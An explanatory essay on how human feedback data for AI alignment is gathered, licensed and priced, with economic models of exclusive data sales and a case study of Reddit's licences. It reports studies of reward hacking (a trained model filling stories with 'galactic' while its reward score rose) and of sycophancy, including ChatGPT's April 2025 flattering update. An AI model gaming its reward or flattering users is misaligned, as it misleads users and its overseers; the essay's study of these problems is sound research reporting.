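# Who will control the human feedback data that alignment depends on

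## What human feedback data is and who holds it

Human feedback data is any record of people's judgements or conversations that developers use to train or test how an AI model behaves. It includes votes between two answers, ratings, corrections and the text of ordinary chats. It partly determines how warmly assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude reply, how readily they correct a user and when they refuse. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, depends on this data because developers train on it and researchers study it to find out what the training rewarded. A fairly small number of platforms, data companies and AI laboratories hold most of it. Small research groups (university laboratories, non-profits and small companies that study AI safety without a large product of their own) have to get it from one of these holders or collect it themselves.

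### From a vote to a trained assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it is poor at conversation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model at this stage that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They usually introduce human preferences at the next stage.

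Suppose a user asks whether a wedding poem is any good. The model writes two answers, one that says the second verse does not scan and suggests a fix, and one that calls the poem wonderful. An annotator reads both and picks one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up one item of preference data. Some developers also ask annotators how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.

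Nobody can ask a person about every answer a model might write, so developers build a stand-in. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. The usual way to fit it goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, the chance that a person prefers A is

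P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, and a two-point gap gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the gap, so a score means little unless it is compared with another score for the same prompt.

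Training uses the known votes to work out the scores. For each pair, the algorithm computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. If the reward model puts A one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset, often tens of thousands of pairs. After training, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

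Developers then use the reward model to train the assistant. The assistant writes a batch of answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs.

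Human votes are no longer the only signal used to train models. For mathematics and code, developers now rely on rewards that a program can check, and models supply a growing share of preference labels (AI feedback). Tact, tone, counselling and judgement remain the hardest to check by program, and much of the worry about an assistant's conduct concerns them.

### Four places the data comes from

Public forums are the oldest source. Reddit readers vote stories and comments up or down, and a researcher can turn two vote counts into a preference. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) did this with a Reddit forum for short fiction. It paired stories written to the same prompt and counted one as preferred only if it had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later. This gave 43,827 training pairs. The voters did not know their votes would be used to train a model. *The Past, Present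 and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 95 papers, describes such people as unknowing raters. The platform holds the posts and votes and controls bulk access to them, although the writers keep their copyright.

People visit comparison websites to vote on models' answers. A visitor to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, types a question, reads answers from two models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site's operator holds the questions, answers and votes, and decides which of them to release.

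Paid annotators write, compare or grade answers. Kirk and colleagues found that almost every paper they reviewed had used crowdworkers, recruited through marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or through annotation vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to judge model answers for AI developers. The developer that commissioned the work receives the data under a contract that often limits how the data can be used. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs roughly $500,000 for about six weeks of deliveries, and warns that the default terms often forbid the buyer to release the results openly.

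The last group is the users of commercial assistants, who press thumbs up or thumbs down, choose between two drafts, or just talk. The company that runs the assistant holds the logs of these conversations and any ratings attached to them, and users can normally retrieve only their own. This feedback can strongly affect a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT added users' thumbs ratings as an extra reward signal, among other changes, and that the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company started to withdraw the update within days. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, but nobody without access to its logs and reward signals could test that diagnosis.

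The four sources are poor substitutes for one another. Reddit voters, crowdworkers playing the part of a user, and people asking their own real questions are different populations doing different tasks, so they reward different things, and one group sometimes rewards what another penalizes.

### Four kinds of access

"Access" to such data can mean at least four things, which holders grant separately: seeing it, training a model on it, publishing results from it, and redistributing it so that others can check the work.

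In 2023, LMSYS, the academic group that started Chatbot Arena, released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of one million real conversations. The accompanying paper, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), presents the release as an open counterpart to the data collection that companies do in private. According to *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), the licence allows both research and commercial model training but forbids recipients to pass on copies. Anyone who wants to check a recipient's work must therefore get the data from LMSYS.

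Other arrangements let researchers study the data and publish their findings, but little more. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) examines ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people agreed to share, for payment, through a data company called Measure Protocol. Only authorised members of the research team could open the conversations, and the paper reports results in aggregate. These restrictions are reasonable because the conversations include talk about health and money, but they also prevent readers from checking the team's classifications.

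Redistribution is the kind of access most often missing, even when the data is publicly visible. Fein and colleagues could read their Reddit test stories, train on similar ones and publish their results, but they released the test set only as a list of some 3,500 comment identifiers, with code that fetches the text from Reddit. They had asked Reddit beforehand what its terms allowed and had received no reply when they submitted the paper. Others can therefore rebuild the test set only as long as Reddit keeps the comments up and lets the code fetch them.

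### What safety researchers do with it

One use is the study of reward hacking, in which an assistant learns to raise its score without getting better. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), attributes this to the gap between the learned score and the true value of an answer. A reward model can fit every recorded vote and still fail on the unusual answers that training steers the assistant toward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this in counselling and story writing when they trained a model against a reward model for 200 steps. The reward score kept rising, but on outside benchmarks the counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling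 replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Such work needs training access. Researchers would not have predicted "galactic" from reading the votes; they had to run the optimisation to find it. Another laboratory can repeat the story half of the experiment, because it used prompts and a reward model that the *LitBench* project had released. The counselling half, where it is surely more worrying for a model to exploit its reward model, used 10,000 private conversation samples and a proprietary reward model built on psychologists' annotations, so outsiders cannot rerun it.

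Researchers have also studied whose values reward models encode. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of real respondents from different social groups. The models differed a good deal in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from closest match to most distant, was much the same across models. On American survey questions, the models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. Reward models are built to grade chat replies rather than bare survey options, so this ranking is better treated as a warning than as an accurate description of whose values they encode. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a reward model's rank on standard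 benchmarks did not predict its gender or occupational bias.

For an audit of this sort, a researcher must be able to run the reward model and needs survey data with demographic labels, but does not need to see the votes used to train the model. Finding out why a reward model favours certain answers requires more access. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". To test how far preference data could remove this difference, the team trained its own reward models from both starting points on identical data, and the difference persisted. This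 experiment required open model weights and the right to train on the preference data. Its result also means that whoever controls the votes does not fully control the reward model's values.

Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when they need correcting, has drawn the most attention, and studying it involves every kind of access. The common explanation is that people vote for flattery and models learn it from the votes. Testing this requires both the votes and the full text of both answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined these in three open datasets. For each dataset, it subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed less with the user from the share in which it agreed more. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's crowdworker data, 8.6 in Chatbot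 Arena's votes, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set gathered across five countries to capture differing values. Much of the gap came from cases in which the user was right. But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. An outsider with only one of these datasets could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

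Other evidence also weakens the claim that sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three models whose makers publish the intermediate versions and nearly all the training data. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. As the team points out, the study could not have been done with the final weights alone. However, open projects take many of their preference labels from AI feedback, so a test of the preference stage is not purely a test of human votes.

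Seeing a sample of the data may not help much. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes retraining on random portions of the preference dataset made for OLMo 3. It took at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce the released model's level of sycophancy, yet removing over 70% of the dataset left that level unchanged. The signal that produces sycophancy is spread thinly across the dataset, so a few thousand pairs, the sort of sample a cautious company might agree to share, would have been too few to reveal the effect.

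None of these datasets records what happens to a person over months of conversation with a commercial assistant. Researchers need conversation logs for that, and small research groups mostly get them by asking individual users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) drew on 300 people who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and donated them. The files could include the list of answers each person had rated. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected, through a survey and a support organisation, 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. They found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the assistants' messages, and published their coding scheme and the resulting labels. Because the 19 volunteers were chosen for having reported harm, their logs cannot show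 how common such harm is. OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of mental distress, which it could make because it has the logs.

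## When it pays to sell data to only one buyer

A good is non-rival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up. OpenAI can study its conversation logs all year, and they will be just as useful to a university that wants to check the findings. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) compares this to a car industry in which every worker could use the industry's entire stock of machinery at the same time. Sharing data would therefore bring large gains, and copying it costs almost nothing. Privacy is the main reason for society to limit sharing.

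Jones and Tonetti built a model of an economy in which firms learn from data. In their main numerical example, a planner who weighed privacy against output would share 56% of each firm's data with other firms. Firms that own the data use all of it themselves but sell only 13% to others, because rivals who learn from the data are more likely to displace them. The example assumes that a firm that sold all its data would last about five years on average. When users own the data, they sell 49% of it, and welfare is within 1% of the planner's result, whereas it is about 7% below that result when firms own the data.

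Jones and Tonetti offer these figures as illustrations, and the result for firms depends heavily on how much they fear displacement. If the threat is weak enough, firms in the model sell more data than the planner would like. The good result for users also depends on the assumption that users cannot promise a buyer that they will sell to nobody else. Where sellers can make that promise, it may be the most valuable thing they offer.

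### One buyer or two

Suppose a seller holds a preference dataset that two rival laboratories, A and B, could use. The seller has no assistant of its own. The laboratories' earnings, before they pay for the data, depend on who has it:

| Who has the data | A earns | B earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A only | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 120 |

If A turns down an exclusive deal, the seller can go to B, and A will earn 20. A would earn 110 with the deal, so it will pay up to 110 − 20 = 90. In an ordinary sale to both, each laboratory earns 60 if it buys and 20 if it declines while its rival buys, so each will pay up to 40. Two ordinary sales therefore bring in at most 80, less than the 90 the seller can get from one exclusive sale.

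Let W be the winner's earnings, L the loser's, and S what each laboratory earns when both have the data. An exclusive sale brings in W − L, and two ordinary sales bring in 2(S − L). The exclusive sale brings in more whenever W + L is larger than 2S, which means the two laboratories earn more in total when only one has the data. Here those totals are 130 with one holder and 120 with two. If each laboratory earned more than 65 when both had the data, selling to both would bring in more. At 70 each, for example, two ordinary sales would bring in 100.

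After paying 90 for exclusive access, A keeps 20, the same as B, and both would have been better off if nobody had offered the data for sale. A pays that much because B would buy the data if A refused. If A's refusal meant the data went unsold, A would pay only 110 − 50 = 60, and the seller would prefer the 80 from two ordinary sales.

A buyer who wants exclusivity also needs a contract it can enforce, unless it buys the seller. Otherwise, once A has paid 90, the seller could collect another 40 from B, and A's earnings would drop to 60. A laboratory that expected this would pay no more than 40.

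The same numbers show why a laboratory might never sell its own data. If A already holds the dataset, as the operator of an assistant holds its users' conversation logs, then A would lose 50 by giving B a copy that is worth only 40 to B, so there is no price that both would accept.

The example is similar to, but simpler than, a model in Montes, Sand-Zantman and Valletti (2017), *The value of personal information in markets with endogenous privacy*. Two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, and customers live along it. Other things being equal, each customer prefers the nearer shop. A data broker knows where half of the customers live, and a shop that buys this information can quote each of them a personal price. If each shop earns 100 when neither has the data, a shop that alone has it earns about 110 and its rival 51. When both have it, they bid against each other for every known customer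 and earn 75 each. Since a shop that refuses to buy would earn 51 when its rival has the data, the broker can charge 59 for an exclusive sale but only 24 to each of two buyers, or 48 in total, so it sells to one.

Montes and colleagues found that the broker still preferred a single buyer when customers could pay to hide, when the broker sold later in the game and when the share of known customers changed. They also let the broker offer the losing shop a blurred version of the data. The broker did best by not selling the blurred version at all, and if it did sell one, by making it as uninformative as possible.

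If hiding was costly enough for customers, one variation could earn the broker more than the exclusive sale. The broker would split the dataset in two and sell each shop the data on the customers nearest to it. The published version of the paper, *The Value of Personal Information in Online Markets with Endogenous Privacy* (2019), therefore limits its claim to a seller who offers the data "in a single block". Such a split would not help an outside researcher much. If one laboratory bought the votes on coding and another bought the votes on counselling, each part would still have only one user.

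### How far this carries over to feedback data

The result could change because a laboratory uses preference data to improve its assistant, whereas a shop uses the broker's data to charge its customers more. If better assistants mostly take users from one another, the earnings will look like those in the table. If they attract people who used no assistant before, both laboratories may gain, and S could easily pass 65. In the extreme case, the laboratories serve separate markets, and each would earn 110 with the data and 50 without it, whatever the other did. The seller could then collect 60 from each.

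Even for consumer data, economists disagree about how general the result is. *Selling customer information to competing firms* (Clavorà Braulin and Valletti, 2016) found that a broker again sells to only one firm when the two firms differ in quality, although selling to both could be efficient. But Montes and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a broker may sell to both firms if the data identifies loyal customers poorly enough. Clavorà Braulin later concluded in a doctoral thesis that exclusive access need not worry competition authorities when the data is only partly informative. Preference data may well be similarly limited, because votes between two answers are noisy and a laboratory usually has other training data.

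Montes and colleagues also assume a single seller with unique data. This assumption fits feedback data fairly well, because its main sources cannot easily replace one another, but it fits less well where two annotation vendors could hire mostly the same people.

When exclusivity does pay, it may drive a rival out of business rather than only lower its profit. If each laboratory needs 30 to cover its running costs, B, left with 20, will close, and A will have paid partly for that closure. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies rivals an input, or customers, that they need to compete. *The impact of access to consumer data on the competitive effects of horizontal mergers and exclusive dealing* derives a milder version, in which a monopoly broker sells to one firm because wide access would make the firms compete harder. The result assumes that antitrust law places no limit on exclusive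 contracts.

Economists have described two ways such contracts can keep out newcomers, despite a classic objection associated with the Chicago school of antitrust. The objection is that a customer who signs away the right to deal with a newcomer loses something, and compensating the customer should usually cost the established firm more than the exclusion is worth. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton argued in 1987 that the firm and its customer can make the newcomer pay, by writing a penalty for switching into the contract. A newcomer then has to undercut the established firm by enough to cover the penalty, and some efficient newcomers will stay away. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley added in 1991 that a newcomer often needs many customers to survive, so each customer may sign for very little, expecting the others to sign anyway.

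The second argument is more worrying for a young laboratory, which would need data from several platforms and vendors. A platform or vendor that signs with an established laboratory has no reason to consider how the deal harms the newcomer's other prospects.

### How a university gets shut out

Now suppose a university that would use the dataset to study sycophancy can pay 1 for it. The university competes with nobody, but its copy might leak to B. A leak would cut A's earnings from 110 to 60, so if the chance of a leak is p, A will lower its offer for the exclusive deal by 50p. The seller therefore gains from adding the university only if p is below 2%.

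A wants to keep the data from B, and the seller wants A's money. The easiest contract to write forbids copies to anyone else, which shuts out the university even though nobody involved objects to research. If the seller had instead made ordinary sales to both A and B, a leak from the university to B would have done no harm, since B would already have the data, and the seller could have taken the extra 1.

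The number 1 may also understate the study's value, because it measures only the university's budget. If the study led every laboratory to make its assistant less sycophantic, most of the benefit would go to users who had no part in the negotiation, and the seller cannot charge them for it.

Whether the risk of a leak exceeds the threshold depends on the kind of access. A researcher who can only view the data on the seller's computers poses a small risk, perhaps below 2%. One who needs to train a model elsewhere poses a larger risk. Giving a researcher the right to redistribute the data in effect makes a leak certain. By this reasoning, exclusive deals should displace redistribution before other kinds of access.

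Researchers can improve their position by buying as a group. If twenty universities paid 1 each and shared a single secure facility, the seller would gain 20 and should accept any leak risk below 40%. The example generously assumes that negotiating a contract costs nothing. A seller's lawyers might well charge more than 1 to draft terms for a single university, and a joint facility would spread that cost too.

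### Who can walk away

So far we have assumed that the seller gets the most a buyer would pay. Montes and colleagues assume this too, and consider it natural when two buyers compete. But in most negotiations the price depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if the deal fails. A common rule, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, gives each side the value of its outside option plus half of what the deal adds.

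A deal with the university adds 1 in total, so the rule sets a price of 0.5. The seller would barely miss that amount. Without a deal, the university would have to use an open dataset that may not suit its question, or collect its own data, which it may be unable to afford. Its position is weak mostly because failing to reach a deal would hurt it more than the seller.

A large laboratory can negotiate a lower price for data because its own users also supply it with ratings. Suppose these ratings let the laboratory that loses an exclusive sale earn 40 instead of 20, and the stronger competition cuts the winner's earnings from 110 to 90. The most a laboratory would pay for exclusivity then falls from 90 to 50. Selling to both laboratories would now bring in only 40, so the seller still earns more from an exclusive sale. The ratings lower the price but don't change the number of buyers, because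 the laboratories' combined earnings are still 130 when one holds the data and 120 when both do.

The people who produce the data have the weakest fallback. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains part of the reason with an example of two users. A platform values full information about each user at 1. The first user values her privacy at 0.5, so the platform can buy her data. If the two users are almost perfectly alike, that purchase also reveals nearly everything about the second user, who then has little left to protect and will accept a price close to zero. But once she sells, the first user cannot protect much by holding out either, so the platform can buy her data for almost nothing too.

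Economists call this effect a data externality, because one person's choice to share changes what others can keep private. It does real harm if the second user cares a lot about privacy. If her privacy were worth 5 to her, the two sales would destroy 5.5 in privacy to give the platform information worth 2. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan reach a related result in *The Economics of Social Data*. As the number of consumers grows, a company that buys their data and resells it captures the entire value of the information.

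Reward models also depend on this similarity between people, because they use some people's ratings to represent everyone's. A single user who withholds her ratings therefore changes almost nothing, so she cannot bargain by threatening to withhold them. Her ratings are harder to replace if her judgements are unusual, because other users' data reveals less about her.

Annotators with rare expertise may not command a higher price. *Market Design for AI*, by Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), models a single dominant AI company that buys creative work, which takes effort to produce. The company pays too little to sustain the best level of effort, and it underpays the most original creators most because it prefers representative data. An intermediary that bargained for all the creators together could correct both problems if it had full information and served its members faithfully. Annotators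 with rare expertise might be underpaid in the same way, though several laboratories compete for them, which the model does not allow for.

Acemoglu and colleagues worry about too much data sharing, while Jones and Tonetti worry about too little. The two views are reasonably compatible if the first is about users giving a platform their data for too little money, and the second is about the platform then passing too little of that data on.

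### What the known deals look like

Public data deals are exclusive less often than the shop model suggests. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) used company announcements, filings and press reports to map 78 deals and tabulate the terms of 24. They describe most licences as non-exclusive and mark only three of the 24 as exclusive. Two of the three are corporate transactions: Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, and Salesforce's takeover of Informatica, whose main business is software for managing data. The third is OpenAI's licence for News Corp's newspapers, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

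This counts against a general rule that data sellers choose one buyer, but it is weaker evidence about human feedback data, because most of the licences cover news, books, images and music. A laboratory denied one newspaper can often license another, so it loses little. Laboratories also buy licences for legal protection. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) lists lower legal risk among the reasons that AI companies sign, and protection from a lawsuit is worth just as much to a laboratory when its rival has it too.

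The public record is also sparse. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 deals, 57 of which disclosed no amount. The disclosed amounts total $677.3 million. Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who produced the material. The theory of data externalities predicts this, but platforms' terms of service would produce the same pattern even if the theory were wrong. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of content-licensing deals at about 280 in April 2026, nearly four times either survey's total, though the page they cite for the count dates from February 2025. Any deal in which the buyer paid for secrecy as well as exclusivity would be missing from all of these figures.

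Buying is also concentrated, with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Perplexity accounting for more than 40% of the deals that Jia and colleagues found. Prices are hard to compare because the parties usually negotiate each deal separately. A more basic problem, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, is that a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and examining it may be enough to copy it. The resulting risk of a bad purchase is worse for a small research group than for a large laboratory, which can spread the cost over many purchases.

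The clearest evidence on the price of exclusivity comes from the neighbouring market for training environments, the simulated workplaces and graded tasks used to train models. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about these environments for Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter. Two founders of companies that build them independently said that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The ratio is 90 to 40, or 2.25, in the worked example and about 2.5 in the shop model, but both have only two possible buyers. A seller who could otherwise find four or five customers needs four or five times the ordinary price just to make up for the lost sales. The founders' figure may only reflect that compensation, so it does not by itself show that buyers pay extra to hold rivals back.

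Ordinary prices are already steep for a university. Interviewees mostly put a single task at $200 to $2,000, so a set of 1,000 costs $200,000 to $2 million.

Paid human feedback may be more exclusive than it appears in the surveys. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list Mercor, which finds experts to produce training data for several AI laboratories, as non-exclusive. That is correct for its service, but under the usual limits in contracts for commissioned data, each dataset a vendor delivers can have a single user even if the vendor works for every laboratory.

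## Reddit: licensing public conversation

Reddit has licensed the same posts to at least two AI companies, but most researchers have less access to them than they had in 2022. The site hosts hundreds of thousands of user-run forums, called subreddits. For years anyone could copy their posts and vote counts in bulk for free, and some of the first work on training language models from human preferences relied on this data.

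### Reddit in early alignment research

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Nisan Stiennon trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The team started with about three million posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and filtered them to 123,169. Reddit supplied only the text, and hired contractors compared pairs of summaries. OpenAI released about 65,000 of these comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to the contractors' choices and used it to train a summariser. Raters preferred the summariser's output to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters.

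The project also produced one of the earliest demonstrations of reward hacking in language models. As the team trained the summariser further to score well on the reward model, its predicted scores kept rising but people liked its summaries less. Eventually, higher predicted scores corresponded to worse summaries.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues released in early 2023, took both its text and its preference judgements from Reddit. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, most of them for questions about subjects such as cooking, law or physics. Early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so the team required the preferred comment in each pair to be the newer one, a rule Fein and colleagues later applied to short fiction. The rule removes that distortion, but voters may still reward a joke, or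 advice that only sounds expert.

The Stanford team collected the comments under the ordinary terms of Reddit's public data interface, without a separate agreement with Reddit. Anyone could then download the pairs, train on them and check the team's work. In 2021, Anthropic also trained preference models on Reddit votes, but it did not publish that data.

### How free access ended

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, which programs use to request posts and comments. Starting that July, heavy users paid $0.24 per 1,000 requests, while non-commercial users could still make 100 requests a minute for free. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, argued that Reddit had no reason to give its data to some of the world's largest companies for nothing. Thousands of subreddits closed for days in protest, and most of the opposition came from people who made or used independent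 Reddit apps.

For a researcher who wanted to train a model, the interface's terms were a bigger obstacle than its fee. Reddit now holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). If each request returned 100 of them, a full copy at the 2023 price would cost about $65,000, roughly an eighth of what Lambert estimates for a small annotation contract. At the free rate, copying them would take just over five years. But the terms did not allow anyone to train a model on the posts without permission from the writers, who hold the rights, and nobody can collect that permission from millions of pseudonymous people.

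Researchers had mostly avoided the interface anyway by using Pushshift, an independent archive that by April 2019 held about 650 million posts and 5.6 billion comments. Reddit cut off the archive's access in May 2023 and later restored it only for use by volunteer subreddit moderators. Old copies still circulate, so researchers can still study how people argued in 2018, but it is much harder to study how they have reacted to AI assistants since 2023.

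In mid-2024 Reddit used its robots.txt file to close the site to most automated crawlers, the programs that search engines and archives use to copy web pages. Crawlers are expected to follow the instructions in this file, but nothing technically forces them to. Within weeks Google was the only large search engine that still showed new Reddit posts. Reddit denied that its licence with Google was the reason and said that some other search companies would not make enforceable promises about AI use. The Internet Archive kept its access at first, but by August 2025 Reddit had blocked its Wayback Machine from most pages to keep AI companies from taking the archived copies (Columbia Journalism Review, *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game*, 2025).

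In 2024, Reddit set up a programme for academics at accredited universities doing non-commercial research. A safety non-profit or small company needs a university partner to take part. Under Reddit's general data terms, recipients may publish findings but may not share the posts, and they must delete whatever users delete. A training set built under these terms shrinks as users delete posts, so a team repeating an experiment a year later will be working with different data. It would be hard to make and release the Stanford dataset under these terms today.

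### The licences and who is excluded

Reddit signed its first large licences in January 2024. The prospectus for its stock-market listing gave their combined value but not the price for each buyer. Reddit announced its licence with Google that February and one with OpenAI in May. The amounts usually quoted for these two, including by Columbia Journalism Review, do not come from Reddit's accounts. The best disclosed figures for the years since are in Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026), a note to its annual report.

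| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licences signed in January 2024, over two to three years | $203 million in total | Disclosed |
| Google's licence | about $60 million a year | Press reports |
| OpenAI's licence | about $70 million a year | Press estimate |
| All revenue outside advertising, 2023 | $15.2 million | Disclosed |
| All revenue outside advertising, 2025 | $140.0 million | Disclosed |
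| Still due under long contracts at the end of 2025, mostly licences | $143.7 million | Disclosed |

The two press figures total about $130 million a year. This is roughly consistent with the $140 million Reddit earned outside advertising in 2025, since that category also includes subscriptions. Of the $143.7 million still due, Reddit expected $118.9 million in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. Without renewals, most of its licence income would stop around the end of 2026.

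Google and OpenAI both have access to Reddit's data, and no known term makes either licence exclusive. Neither deal is among the three exclusive ones that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found. When an analyst asked in July 2026 whether there were other buyers, Huffman answered "Of course" and described an expanding market for different uses and scales (Reddit, 2026). Reddit may not have chosen a single buyer because, as in the worked example of an exclusive sale, exclusivity would pay only if one company offered more than all the others together. At the press estimates, that means more than $130 million a year.

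Small research groups are therefore excluded by price and by the need for Reddit's permission. Because Google did not buy exclusivity, Reddit could still license the archive to a university or safety laboratory for a token fee. A group of universities could also make a joint offer, though matching Google's reported price would cost twenty of them $3 million each per year.

Reddit still has a commercial reason to be careful about offering universities cheap copies of its data. It hopes to sell the data to more companies, and they would have less reason to pay if a university's copy leaked. Google and OpenAI would lose little if a rival got a leaked copy, because neither paid for exclusive access.

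### The talks with Google

Reddit's chief executive told analysts in July 2026 that AI companies use the site's data for initial training, in post-training "to teach models how to talk", and as a source for looking up answers. Post-training includes preference training, so the licences are partly about feedback data, although Reddit does not disclose how much of the price is for that use.

That month, Reddit's leaders had discussed ending Google's right to train on Reddit's content when the 2024 agreement expired, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Quartz. Reddit's shares fell 9%. eMarketer's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* quotes the company's public response that it would negotiate "just like any business should". Huffman told analysts that a wide range of outcomes was possible and that training, ordinary search links and AI-written search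 summaries were "all independent decisions".

The $60 million fee is roughly 2% of Reddit's revenue, which was about $3.09 billion over the four quarters to September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. Traffic matters more. Google has long sent Reddit visitors who see its advertisements, but Google's AI summaries now often answer people's questions on the search page.

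The bargaining rule from the previous section shows how lost visits affect the price. Suppose access to Reddit is worth 200 to Google, and granting it costs Reddit 40 in advertising because AI answers replace some visits. The two companies split the gain of 160 equally, so Google pays 40 + 80 = 120. If the lost visits are worth 100 instead, the price rises to 150. If they are worth more than 200, no price suits both companies and Reddit should refuse.

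Reddit can count lost visits as a cost of the licence only if it would keep them by refusing. If Google could answer the same questions from other websites, Reddit would lose the visitors either way, so the licence would cost it nothing and the price would be 100. Reddit's dependence on Google can lower the price further. If the licence costs Reddit 40, but refusing would lead Google to send fewer visitors through ordinary links, at a cost of 60, the price drops from 120 to 90 because Reddit has more to lose by refusing. This explains why Huffman would want the search links and the licence treated as separate decisions.

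Google also has alternatives, because it has had years of access to old posts, and a model already trained on them keeps what it learned when a licence ends. Reddit adds about a billion posts and comments a quarter, and these new ones are most valuable for answering questions about current products or events. Google's summaries cited Reddit more than any other site between August 2024 and June 2025, according to figures in Columbia Journalism Review, so Google would find new posts harder to replace than old ones.

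This also helps explain the fees Reddit wants. Its executives have floated dynamic pricing, under which Reddit would earn more as its posts became more important to AI answers, and a deal in which Google would encourage its users to contribute to Reddit's forums. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) contrasts payment by use with a flat fee for unlimited use. Under a flat fee, Google pays the same however many visits to Reddit its answers replace, whereas a fee per use would rise as Reddit lost more visits. A fee per use could in principle suit small research groups, which use little data. But a fee based on citations in AI answers does not set a price for the right to train a reward model. In September 2025, Reddit and several publishers backed a common standard for licensing terms, but a month later no large AI company had agreed to honour it.

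By October 2026 Reddit's position had weakened in one respect. Visits from search engines fell by more than a million a week on average that month, and Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) describes Huffman's warning that daily users, about 130 million, could decline by a low double-digit percentage before the end of the year. The shares fell 29% the next day, about three times the drop that followed the news about the licence, though Reddit had also forecast slower revenue growth. Fewer visits from Google leave Reddit with less to lose by refusing a deal, but they also reduce the revenue that makes refusal easy to afford.

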